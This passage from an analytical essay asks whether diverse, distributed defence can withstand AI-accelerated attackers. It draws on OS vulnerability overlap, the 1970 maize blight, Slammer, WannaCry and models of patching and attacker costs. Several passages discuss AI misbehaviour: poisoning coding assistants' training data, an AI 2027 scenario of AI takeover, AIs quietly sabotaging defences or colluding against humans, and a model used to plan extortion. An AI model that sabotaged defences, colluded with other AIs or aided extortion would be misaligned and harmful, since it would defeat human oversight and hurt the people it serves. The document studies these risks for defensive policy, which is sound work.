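Security flaws are better evidence than accidental wrong answers, because a program that gives a wrong answer is not necessarily one that an attacker can exploit. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined flaws in 11 server operating systems, using entries from 1994 to 2011 in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue. It kept 2,270 flaws after removing vague, disputed and duplicate entries. The systems came from four families, Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD (a group of free systems with common ancestry). The table gives a few of the 55 possible pairs of systems.

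| Pair of systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 | 444 | 17 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

A region that ran half its hospitals on Windows 2003 and half on Windows 2008 would have gained very little protection, because 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003. Mixing operating system families would have helped much more.

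Garcia and colleagues also counted flaws that affected larger groups of systems. They considered only locked-down servers that had no extra applications and that an attacker could reach only over a network. In 18 years, 180 flaws affected more than one system in this setting, but only seven affected four or more, and the most widespread affected six. None of the seven affected all four families. If a region had split its hospitals evenly among the families, each recorded flaw would have left at least a quarter of them unaffected.

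This is probably the best measured support for diversity as a defence against attackers, but it may understate or overstate the benefit. Garcia and colleagues assumed that one attack method works on every system with a given flaw, although an attacker may need a separate method for each, which makes diversity look weaker than it was. But the database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, and its lists of affected systems can be incomplete, which can make diversity look stronger. For example, the entry for one flaw in a remote login service named four systems but linked to notices from two more. These counts would also have missed the file-notification weakness that four operating systems had for about 20 years.

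Real hospitals also run applications, often the same ones on different operating systems. Garcia and colleagues cite Rajnovic's analysis of 2,356 security notices from 2000 to 2010, in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. They object that it counted vendors instead of products and included software that matters little on servers. For a hospital whose reception desk, pharmacy and laboratory all depend on applications, this higher figure may be more relevant.

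### One trait in most of the maize

The maize blight of 1970 is a standard example of the danger of uniform crops. Since the early 1960s, American seed companies had widely used a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stopped plants from producing working pollen and so saved companies the cost of removing the tassels by hand. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85 to 90% of the maize grown in 1970 had the trait. When breeders introduced it, nobody knew that it made plants unusually susceptible to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that was then a minor nuisance in the United States.

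In the spring of 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote that corn hybrids were genetically varied because breeders used many different inbred lines (AgWeb, *When the Corn Died*). But most of the seed had the same trait, and a new race of the fungus was especially damaging to plants that had it.

UW–Madison Plant Pathology (2025) describes a trial in which researchers isolated the trait's effect by planting lines of maize that were genetically identical except for the trait. The plants with it were susceptible to disease, and the plants without it were resistant. The disease was apparently yellow leaf blight, which is related to southern leaf blight, but the trial gave an early sign of what southern leaf blight would soon do.

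Bauer puts the national loss at about 15% of the crop. The July 1970 forecast was 83 bushels per acre, and the December estimate of the harvest was about 72. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, also gives 15%, at a cost of $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives about 16%, but AgWeb gives 25%.

The damage was uneven. Nearly the whole crop died on some farms. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's harvest with its usual trend, and finds yields far below expectation in the south-east but stable or higher in the north and west. The fungus needs warm, damp weather, and Bauer reports that drought held it back in the western Corn Belt, so the damage depended on the weather as well as the trait. Almost nine plants in ten had the weakness, and the country lost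 about one bushel in seven. A reader commenting on Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) questions how much of that loss the blight caused, since Florida's harvest fell about as far in 1977 and 1998.

American yields recovered quickly and set a record in 1971. Farmers in the worst-hit areas had planted more of the resistant seed, although Bauer thinks the disease did less harm that year mainly because the weather was cool and dry. According to Jerald Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, the remedy was in place two years after the epidemic, following one cycle of seed production, and the average yield was then 10% higher than ever before.

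Resistant maize was only 10 to 15% of the crop in 1970, far too little to replace the lost harvest. But seed companies could multiply it, and they would have had to start from a much smaller stock if every plant had carried the trait that made maize susceptible. Similarly, a few hospitals with a different system could show the others which system still works.

### Attackers who search

None of these cases involved an intelligent attacker. Knight and Leveson's test cases were random, not chosen to make programs fail. The blight could not choose when to attack or search for a way around the plants' resistance. Even the operating-system data record flaws that many people found for many reasons, not one attacker's effort to defeat several systems at once. Critics of distributed defence can therefore accept all of this evidence and still deny that it applies to a capable adversary, who would look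 for whatever the defenders have in common.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows what such a search can achieve. The formula averages over the inputs that come up in ordinary use, but an attacker can choose to send only the hard ones. In the earlier example, two versions fail together on one ordinary input in 25,000. If every input is hard, they fail together 4% of the time, a thousand times as often. Failure rates under random testing are therefore weak evidence of how well the versions resist an attacker who chooses the inputs.

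An attacker doesn't need a shared weakness if they can find a different one in each defender. If Knight and Leveson's 27 programs protected 27 separate hospitals, and an attacker could pick from the million test cases, the best single case would defeat eight hospitals. A different case for each hospital would defeat 21, since only six programs never failed. Picking a case for each program would also defeat 21 of the 48 programs that the AI agents wrote. So the low overlap between programs, the main advantage of diversity, does little against an attacker who is willing to treat each target separately.

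Operating systems have the same problem. NetBSD and Ubuntu had no recorded flaws in common, but NetBSD had 143 of its own and Ubuntu had 90. An attacker who can find a flaw in each system doesn't need a shared one. An AI model that finds flaws in any program would be a general jump in the sense used earlier, even if every flaw it found were unique to one product.

An attacker may also be able to create an overlap. Ghanem notes that researchers have steered AI coding tools towards insecure suggestions by planting a few files in the tools' training data. Anyone who did this to a widely used body of public code could give otherwise unrelated companies the same weakness.

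Deliberately different methods hold up better, but only when they protect the same target. In the example with angles and distances, suppose a hospital uses one check of each kind and an intruder must get past both. The chance that both fail is 36 in a million for either kind of input, so the intruder gains nothing by choosing between them. If the hospital had used method A twice, choosing angle inputs would have raised the intruder's chance from 164 to 324 in a million.

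Separate hospitals don't get this benefit. If half of them use only method A and the other half only method B, the attacker sends angle inputs to the first half and distance inputs to the second. Each check then fails 1.8% of the time instead of 1%. Each hospital needs some variety of its own, such as an electronic system to detect false drug orders and a pharmacist who questions strange doses, to resist an attacker who adapts.

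### What each extra design costs the attacker

Supporters can reply that finding a different flaw in each design takes more work as the number of designs grows. Garcia and colleagues make this argument for critical systems that run several copies of a service and can tolerate some corrupted copies. If the copies are identical, one zero-day can defeat as many of them as the attacker needs. If they have no flaws in common, the attacker needs a separate zero-day for each copy, and a vendor may patch the first before the last is ready.

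The delay can greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker wants to hit all four designs on the same day and looks for one flaw at a time, taking three months to find each. Each month, a design's maker has a 10% chance of fixing a flaw the attacker has already found. The first flaw then has to go unfixed for nine months, the second for six and the third for three. These waits total 18 months, so the chance that every flaw still works is 0.9 to the power of 18, or 15%. The table shows how this chance changes with the attacker's speed.

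| Time to find each flaw | 4 designs | 10 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 15% | less than 1 in a million |
| Two weeks | 73% | 9% |
| Three days | 94% | 62% |

The numbers in the table are invented, and they overstate the attacker's difficulty, because an attacker could replace a flaw that stopped working or search for several at once. They still illustrate that diversity protects well while attackers find flaws slowly compared with how fast makers fix them, and that most of this protection disappears if searching becomes fast. AI models found flaws in every major operating system in 2026, so attackers may already be moving toward the faster searches in the table's lower rows.

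Money can limit even an attacker who has enough time. In the earlier example of firms that share an AI model, defeating the model cost $1 million and each firm was worth $10,000 to the attacker, so a criminal would profit if the model had 1,000 users but not if it had 50. Spreading the 1,000 firms evenly over 20 designs would therefore make them all unprofitable to attack. But if AI cut the cost of an attack to $20,000 per design, this would take more than 500 designs. Only the total cost and the time would limit an attacker who did not seek profit.

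How much diversity helps also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to shut every hospital in a region must defeat every design those hospitals use, but extra designs make no more work for a thief who needs a virus from only one laboratory.

AI could make new software designs cheaper, as well as attacks. A hospital group might one day ask an agent for a new version of its records software every month. But if AI-written versions share the same mistakes, as many of Ron and colleagues' programs did, one attack could work against several versions. Nearly a third of the three-program groups in their study still failed on at least one case.

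The hardest designs to attack are probably those that force the attacker to do a different kind of work, such as a pharmacy that can run on paper for a week or a laboratory whose freezers have no network connection. Such fallbacks are slow and awkward in ordinary times, and staff must practise them to be able to use them in an emergency.

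## Whether defenders can respond in time

The third premise of the objection is that defenders cannot respond in time. A jump is sudden only relative to the time a defender needs to respond. If criminals take a month to learn a new method, a browser maker might respond in time even if a hospital could not. Patching is a good test of the premise because the dates of fixes and attacks are usually on record.

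### How exposure falls after a fix

Suppose 90% of machines install a new patch within seven days, with a constant fraction of the remaining machines installing it each day. The share still exposed after t days is then 10^(−t/7), which is almost 99% after an hour, 72% after a day, 10% after a week and about 5 in 100,000 after 30 days. The number of machines an attacker can reach therefore depends heavily on how soon after the patch's release they use the flaw.

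In this model, the share of machines exposed depends only on the ratio of the attacker's delay to the defenders' patching time. If an attack comes after a tenth of the time defenders need to patch 90% of machines, 79% are still exposed, and if it comes after twice the time they need, 1% are. Halving the patching time therefore helps defenders as much as doubling the attacker's delay. With a zero-day, patching can't start until a patch exists, and until then every machine that runs the software stays exposed.

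Real patching has a long tail. Machines that update themselves are patched quickly, and those still unpatched after that belong to owners who are slow, short of staff or unable to change the machine at all. The table compares the simple model with a group in which 5% of machines never receive the patch and the others install it slightly faster, so that both groups reach 90% after a week.

| Days after the patch | Exposed, one rate for all | Exposed, 5% never patched |
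|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 67% |
| 7 | 10% | 10% |
| 14 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 30 | 0.005% | 5% |

A manager would hardly notice the difference in the first week. After a month, about 5 of a region's 100,000 hospital machines would be exposed in the first case and about 5,000 in the second.

One exposed machine may also be enough to let an intruder into a hospital. Even at the single constant rate, hospitals with 1,000 machines would need three weeks to get down to an average of one exposed machine each, and 63% of them would still have at least one. A hospital therefore stays exposed for much longer than a typical machine in it.

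### Slammer, January 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself between machines without human help. The fastest worm researchers had seen by 2003 was Slammer, also called Sapphire, which used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public.

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within 10 minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing airlines to cancel flights and cash machines to stop working. *Slammer Worm Dissection*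 (2003), by the same team, adds that the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, failed.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise and to block without disrupting anything else. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

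An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, with the number of infections doubling about every 37 minutes. At that rate, starting from one machine, it would have reached about 850 machines after six hours and 75,000 after ten. Slammer would have reached 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes at its initial speed, and took longer only because it clogged the networks it was spreading through. Defenders who blocked each worm six hours after its release would have prevented nearly all of Code Red's infections but none of Slammer's.

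Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms as fast as Slammer must be automatic. They also noted that unusual software, running on fewer than about 20,000 machines, had seemed fairly safe from worms that search at random, because such worms seldom hit those machines. But one that fast could infect a group of that size in under an hour. A hospital with a rare records system still avoids the flaws in popular ones, but it can no longer count on attackers taking a long time to find it.

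### WannaCry, May 2017

Fourteen years later, defenders again had a fix that many had not installed. WannaCry was ransomware that could spread by itself, locking computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017 for the flaw WannaCry exploited. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's health service, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it. The attack came on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

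The WannaCry attack began eight weeks after the first alert. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. If English hospitals had patched at the constant rate in the model, about one machine in 100 million would still have been exposed when the attack began.

NHS Digital told the National Audit Office that most of the NHS devices infected by WannaCry ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, so most of the damage came from slow patching. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches, and some of these machines were inside medical scanners that only the supplier could update. Trusts could have protected even unpatched machines by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

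The central authorities had little power to speed up the response. The Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not order them to improve. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, when the attack was widely reported in the news, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the patches. Some of the delay was because many practices close at weekends, but attackers can choose to strike then.

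A single security researcher from outside the health service stopped WannaCry on the evening of 12 May by activating a kill switch, a mechanism in the software that made it stop locking devices. Twenty-nine of the 34 infected trusts were in two NHS regions, and NHS England thinks this is because the attack reached them earlier in the day. Other trusts probably escaped because the researcher found the kill switch in the few hours before the attack would have reached them. Supporters of distributed defence can fairly point out that no authority had assigned the researcher the job. But stopping the attack depended on a feature of this particular ransomware, and the next attacker may not include a kill switch.

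The hospitals that still worked were able to help the others. Of the 25 infected trusts that provided acute care, 20 went on treating emergencies throughout the weekend. The other five sent some patients elsewhere, and by the following Tuesday only two hospitals were still doing so. NHS England estimated that the attack led to about 19,500 cancelled appointments. Of the 80 affected trusts, 46 were not infected by the worm but still reported disruption. Some had switched off their email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no timely advice, and others could not get records or test results from an infected neighbour.

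Slammer and WannaCry are well known because they succeeded, so they are not evidence of how often defenders patch too late. They do show that defenders may not have installed a fix just because one is available. Both attacks came weeks or months after the fix, and defenders who had installed it by then were safe from infection. If AI shortens that gap from months to days, many more defenders will still be unpatched when an attack comes, as some hospitals were in 2017.

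### Head starts

One remedy is to give defenders the new capability first. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws while the public had no access. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such periods "adaptation buffers" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A buffer begins when the most advanced models show what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when models available to anyone can do it.

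Toner argues that building the best model becomes more expensive every year, while matching last year's best becomes cheaper. A policy aimed only at the leading developers can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters. It is harder to keep terrorists from getting a model with a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to help a novice attack a power grid, because more people can afford such a model each year. She therefore thinks these models will eventually spread and that defenders should make good use of the time before they do.

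She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by releasing open versions later. They can also predict dangerous abilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with biological work, so that preparation starts sooner. Her suggestions for using the buffer include training the operators of power and water systems, putting AI into security products, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling masks. She calls these suggestions a sketch, since she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity.

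Estimates of the buffer's length vary with what people measure. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. An attacker who can rent larger computers only has to wait until a capable model is available to download. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight hacking model was four to seven months behind the leaders. The hospital in the earlier example renews its systems every two years, so that lag is at most 30% of its cycle.

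Defenders also have to fit several tasks into the buffer. Suppose it lasts six months, and software makers spend two months finding flaws and one month writing and testing fixes. Users then have three months to install them. That is more than enough for browsers, which need a week. But a hospital group that patches half of its unpatched machines every three months would still have half of its machines exposed when attackers caught up.

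Toner admits that the strategy may fail if the buffer is too short or several new threats arrive together. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because downloaded models can't be recalled. She is much less hopeful that adaptation will help against AI systems that themselves try to take control.

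### The gatekeeper

During a head start, somebody must keep the capability from attackers and decide which defenders may have it. Supporters of distributed defence who want head starts therefore accept some central control. A head start differs from permanent restriction mainly in how long it lasts. Toner supports limited, targeted delays but thinks permanent restriction would be ineffective and harm freedom. She compares permanent restriction to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

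In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add that restricting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The experience with nuclear weapons suggests how much effort lasting control can take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear inspectors also have a physical material to track, while anyone can copy a stolen AI model.

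The gatekeeper can avoid choosing among thousands of hospitals by giving the model to the makers of operating systems and medical software, who can find and fix flaws for all their customers. The hospitals then need only the patches. This keeps the list of trusted organisations short, but it also gives those organisations temporary power over everyone else, because the model is equally good at finding flaws to exploit. Leaving offensive skills out of models, as Buterin prefers, would avoid this problem, but a model without those skills is presumably also less useful for finding flaws to fix.

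A head start helps defenders much less against some dangers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Having the better model for six months helps only if defenders can turn it into protection, which usually takes far longer in medicine than in software.

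### When both sides invest more

Any head start with a new tool eventually ends, and both sides then have it. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, which researchers often measure by how much each side must spend to succeed. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how this balance changes when both sides increase their efforts equally. In several kinds of conflict, they expect such increases to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

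Their model of zero-days shows why. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. If the two sides search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has a probability of (N − D)/N of being one that the defender missed. The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is therefore

S = A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found everything. With 100 flaws, two sides that each find 10 leave the attacker with 9 zero-days, because they rarely find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and it reaches zero when the defender has found them all.

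In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but Slammer and WannaCry both used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. The last column of the table assumes that each fix has reached only 90% of machines, and gives the number of the attacker's flaws that still work on a typical machine.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Every machine has every fix | Each fix has reached 90% of machines |
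|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 17.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

With slow patching, the defender's later advantage is much smaller, and even a perfect search leaves the attacker with ten usable flaws. Buterin's optimism about AI bug finding mostly applies to the middle column, but a hospital with old scanners is in the right-hand column.

Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a weak point must be safe there, and with enough investment must be able to cover every weak point. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions but think that defence against drone swarms may. For software, they add that defenders must find flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

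They also concluded that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws. The similarity between AI models that makes them poor checks on one another could therefore be useful here. If a software maker checks its code before release with the same kind of model that attackers use, it is likely to find the flaws they would have found. This would be less effective against an attacker with an unusual model.

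Equal investment is a strong assumption. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to organisations that lag behind in security, and points out that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. If the attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender only 10, the attacker has 81 zero-days. Large technology firms may reach the stage where defence wins while smaller firms, whose own software nobody checks, are still at the one where attackers gain most.

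According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the aim is to improve defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government choosing policies, but the order of events matters for the objection, because a long-run advantage does little for defenders who fail before they reach it.

In biology, attackers may keep the advantage for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. Vaccines cannot cover every weak point, because defenders cannot prepare one for every possible pathogen. Filtering the air works against almost anything airborne, including new pathogens, but only where filters have been installed. Buterin's programme therefore comes closer to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's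 conditions with filters than with vaccines.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario giving their best guess about the coming effects of superhuman AI. It led to a detailed argument that year about whether defenders could respond in time. In one version, an AI system called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone, mainly with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. He found this inconsistent with AI curing cancer by 2029, which also happens in the scenario. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings.

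He also estimated how much such defences could cut the transmission of a disease: better air by a factor of 4, early warning to infected people by 3 and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. The combined factor is 18, enough to stop a disease that otherwise spreads from each infected person to 15 others. The estimate assumes that the measures reach everybody. If each reached only half of the people or places it was meant for, the combined factor would be about 3, each infected person would infect about five others, and the outbreak would still grow.

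Buterin set his own conditions for a successful defence. Local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of them. The AI must also be unable to hack every region's defences at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. He conceded that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of all the others. Most of the disagreement is about how large that lead would have to be.

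In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a friendly rival AI could defeat any particular plan of attack if it had prepared carefully. But he expected the leading companies to merge or crush their competitors before then, and thought a six-month lead was "probably too big". The stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubted this would happen, because he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back more than three months.

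Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that a delay of six months seemed fine, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. Suppose the attacker needs three years to build that infrastructure, and the defenders need three years to protect every building but start six months later. When the attacker is ready, the defenders have finished five sixths of the work. If the attacker needs only one year, they have finished one sixth. Davidson's argument is therefore strong for attacks that need armies of robots but weak for attacks that need only software, such as the Slammer worm, which spread in ten minutes.

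A six-month lead, like the lag of open-weight models, also matters more when progress is fast. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking, the leader is 2.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable. Kokotajlo was thinking of a period when AI speeds up its own development, so the faster rate is closer to the situation that worries him.

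A rival with the right technology is also not enough if nobody uses that technology beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by AI, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. One example proves little, since defenders sometimes prepare in advance, as Microsoft did with its two patches. But the hospitals that ignored the alerts in 2017 support his suspicion that people often act only after the damage occurs.

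Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the rivals would be independent. In the scenario, the best AI systems belong to one coalition, so they would design the filters and vaccines, and could quietly design them badly. He added that even hundreds of leading companies might not solve this, because they would all train their AI with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden worried that several untrustworthy AI systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them might do better by making a deal with humans and exposing the others.

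Demski argues that shared training methods could make AIs fail together, as a shared power supply could disable all three fire alarms. If five companies each have a 30% chance of building a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% if their outcomes are independent, but only 30% if they all succeed or fail together. AI models share some wrong answers, which makes some overlap in their failures likely, but nobody has measured whether they would share a hostile goal.

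## What limits an attack on everyone at once

The last premise of the objection is that an attacker can use a capability jump widely, and will. An attacker able to defeat every hospital may still not defeat them all, because each attack takes resources and may alert the hospitals not yet attacked. How much this restrains attackers depends on what they want, and AI is already weakening the restraint on criminals.

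### Why criminals ignore most weak targets

Most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many of them neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) explains this by the cost of attacking a whole population. One person may be only as safe as their weakest defence, but a criminal who attacks millions of people has to cover the cost of attacking all of them, including the many who yield nothing. Knowing the name of one user's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

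Suppose it costs a criminal $1 to find each name, and one account in 10,000 then yields $2,000. Finding a million names costs $1 million, and the criminal collects $200,000 from 100 victims. Those victims were easy to rob, but the criminal had no cheap way to tell which of the million they were.

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, challenges the assumption in traditional security advice that an attacker keeps trying until something works. About two billion people were online when he wrote, so even two million criminals would have been outnumbered 1,000 to one, and few users could have had so persistent an attacker. A criminal attack pays only if the average gain, counting failures as well as successes, exceeds the average cost. Herley concludes that most assets survive because nobody targets them, not because they are strong. A hospital may therefore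 have a clean record because attacking it costs criminals too much, and that record would not show what will happen when the costs fall.

Some attacks, such as spam, cost hardly more against a million people than against a thousand. In that case "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley said at a conference, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. Attacks that need work on each target reach far fewer people. In *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, a set of slides on one of Herley's papers, Roitzsch (2010) compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage would reach 386 people. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, such an attacker needs unusually valuable victims and a way to identify them.

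Attackers who break in may also struggle to make money from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Roitzsch adds that mass attacks flood the market with passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers their price.

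### When AI does the work

Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents can be useful to attackers if they outperform people in only one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication. They expect agents to do so in all four eventually, which would let average criminals buy expertise that is now rare.

Scale matters most for the argument about costs. If software can find each dog's name for one cent, the criminal in the example spends $10,000 and still collects $200,000. The attack becomes profitable when the cost per name falls below 20 cents, so a fall from 25 to 15 cents changes the criminal's best choice from attacking nobody to attacking a million people. Steady progress can again look sudden, although less so when targets differ in value and difficulty.

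AI also makes it less important to pick the right victims. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and a criminal needs one success in every 20 attacks, the criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. To show how hard this is, Herley notes that mammograms are only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive in women with cancer as in women without it. But if AI cut the cost of each attack by 99%, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the sign would need to be only five times as common. Herley suggests that defenders could make the search harder with decoys, such as fake bank accounts that waste the attacker's effort. Nine convincing decoys for every real target would raise the required ratio from five to 50.

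Software with few users also loses some of its protection. Criminals have preferred popular software because more users make it easier to recover the cost of an attack. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out that an application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. They expect AI to find simple flaws in thousands of less popular products. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that some infrastructure relies on components that hardly anyone maintains. A records system that only a dozen hospitals use may have been safe mainly because attacking it would have earned too little.

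Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to tailor the extortion to each victim, which used to be too expensive to do for millions of people. They had language models search about half a million Enron emails for passwords. The models found over 600, and more than 95% of the results were correct. An ordinary tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. The models cost $60 to $100 to run and the tool cost $1.50, so criminals would not always choose the models. Carlini and colleagues accept that some of the attacks they studied were still too expensive to use widely, but expect prices to keep falling. Schneier, Adkins and Evron mention an August 2025 case in which, according to Anthropic, a criminal used its model Claude to decide which data to steal and how much money to demand.

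Cheaper attacks also raise the standard that defenders must meet. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the chance of blocking an attack, p, at which attacking stops paying. If an attack costs c and a success brings in b, the condition is

p > 1 − c/b

If each attempt costs $1,000 and a success is worth $10,000, a hospital must block more than 90% of attempts to deter a criminal. If the cost falls to $10, it must block more than 99.9%. A hospital can therefore become a worthwhile target without its defences getting any worse.

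### The first victim's warning

An attacker who can make a profit from every hospital still has to reach them before they hear about the attack. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of exposing the method. The chance that the method is still secret after n attacks is 0.95^n, so exposure is about 51% likely after 14 attacks and about 92% likely after 50. On average, it comes with the 20th attack. If the remaining hospitals could then protect themselves at once, the attacker would defeat about 20 of 1,000 hospitals, even if none could have withstood the method.

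Real defenders need time to respond, and attacks continue in the meantime. The table assumes that every attack succeeds and that hospitals need seven days to protect themselves once the method is known.

| Hospitals attacked per day | Average number defeated, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

Hospitals with identical software can protect one another if the attacker reaches them at different times, because those hit first can warn the rest. An attack on all of them on the same day removes this protection. It almost certainly exposes the attacker's method, but too late for a warning to help.

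Warning also depends on the first victims noticing the attack and working out what happened, which can take a long time. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) cites a study in which zero-day attacks lasted from 19 to 900 days, with an average of 312, before the public learned of the flaw. Most affected few computers. Attackers seem to have kept their methods secret by using them sparingly, which spared most defenders but gave them no warning. These data are old and leave out attacks that nobody discovered.

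Many simultaneous attacks need preparation. If the attacker has to enter each of 1,000 hospitals in advance and stay hidden until the chosen day, each entry risks exposing the plan. If that risk is 5% per hospital, the plan has practically no chance of staying secret. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 37%. The Slammer worm avoided this problem because it needed no preparation inside its targets. An attack through a shared supplier would mostly avoid it too, since one entry could reach every customer. Using different suppliers therefore helps partly by making the attacker prepare in more places.

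### Many attempts against many layers

AI may also let attackers make enormous numbers of attempts, each different from the last. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines whether several layers of defence around one target can withstand this. In one of its models, attackers learn from their failures, and a layer stays open to them once they have beaten it. Each attempt risks detection, and if the defender detects an attacker, it removes them and repairs every broken layer.

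Lohn gives an example with 15 layers of defence that each take an average of 20 attempts to beat, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. A given attacker has about a one in two million chance of getting through all 15 unnoticed. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers lowers that chance to about one in 50 million. Lohn concludes that modest improvements in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential growth in the number of attacks.

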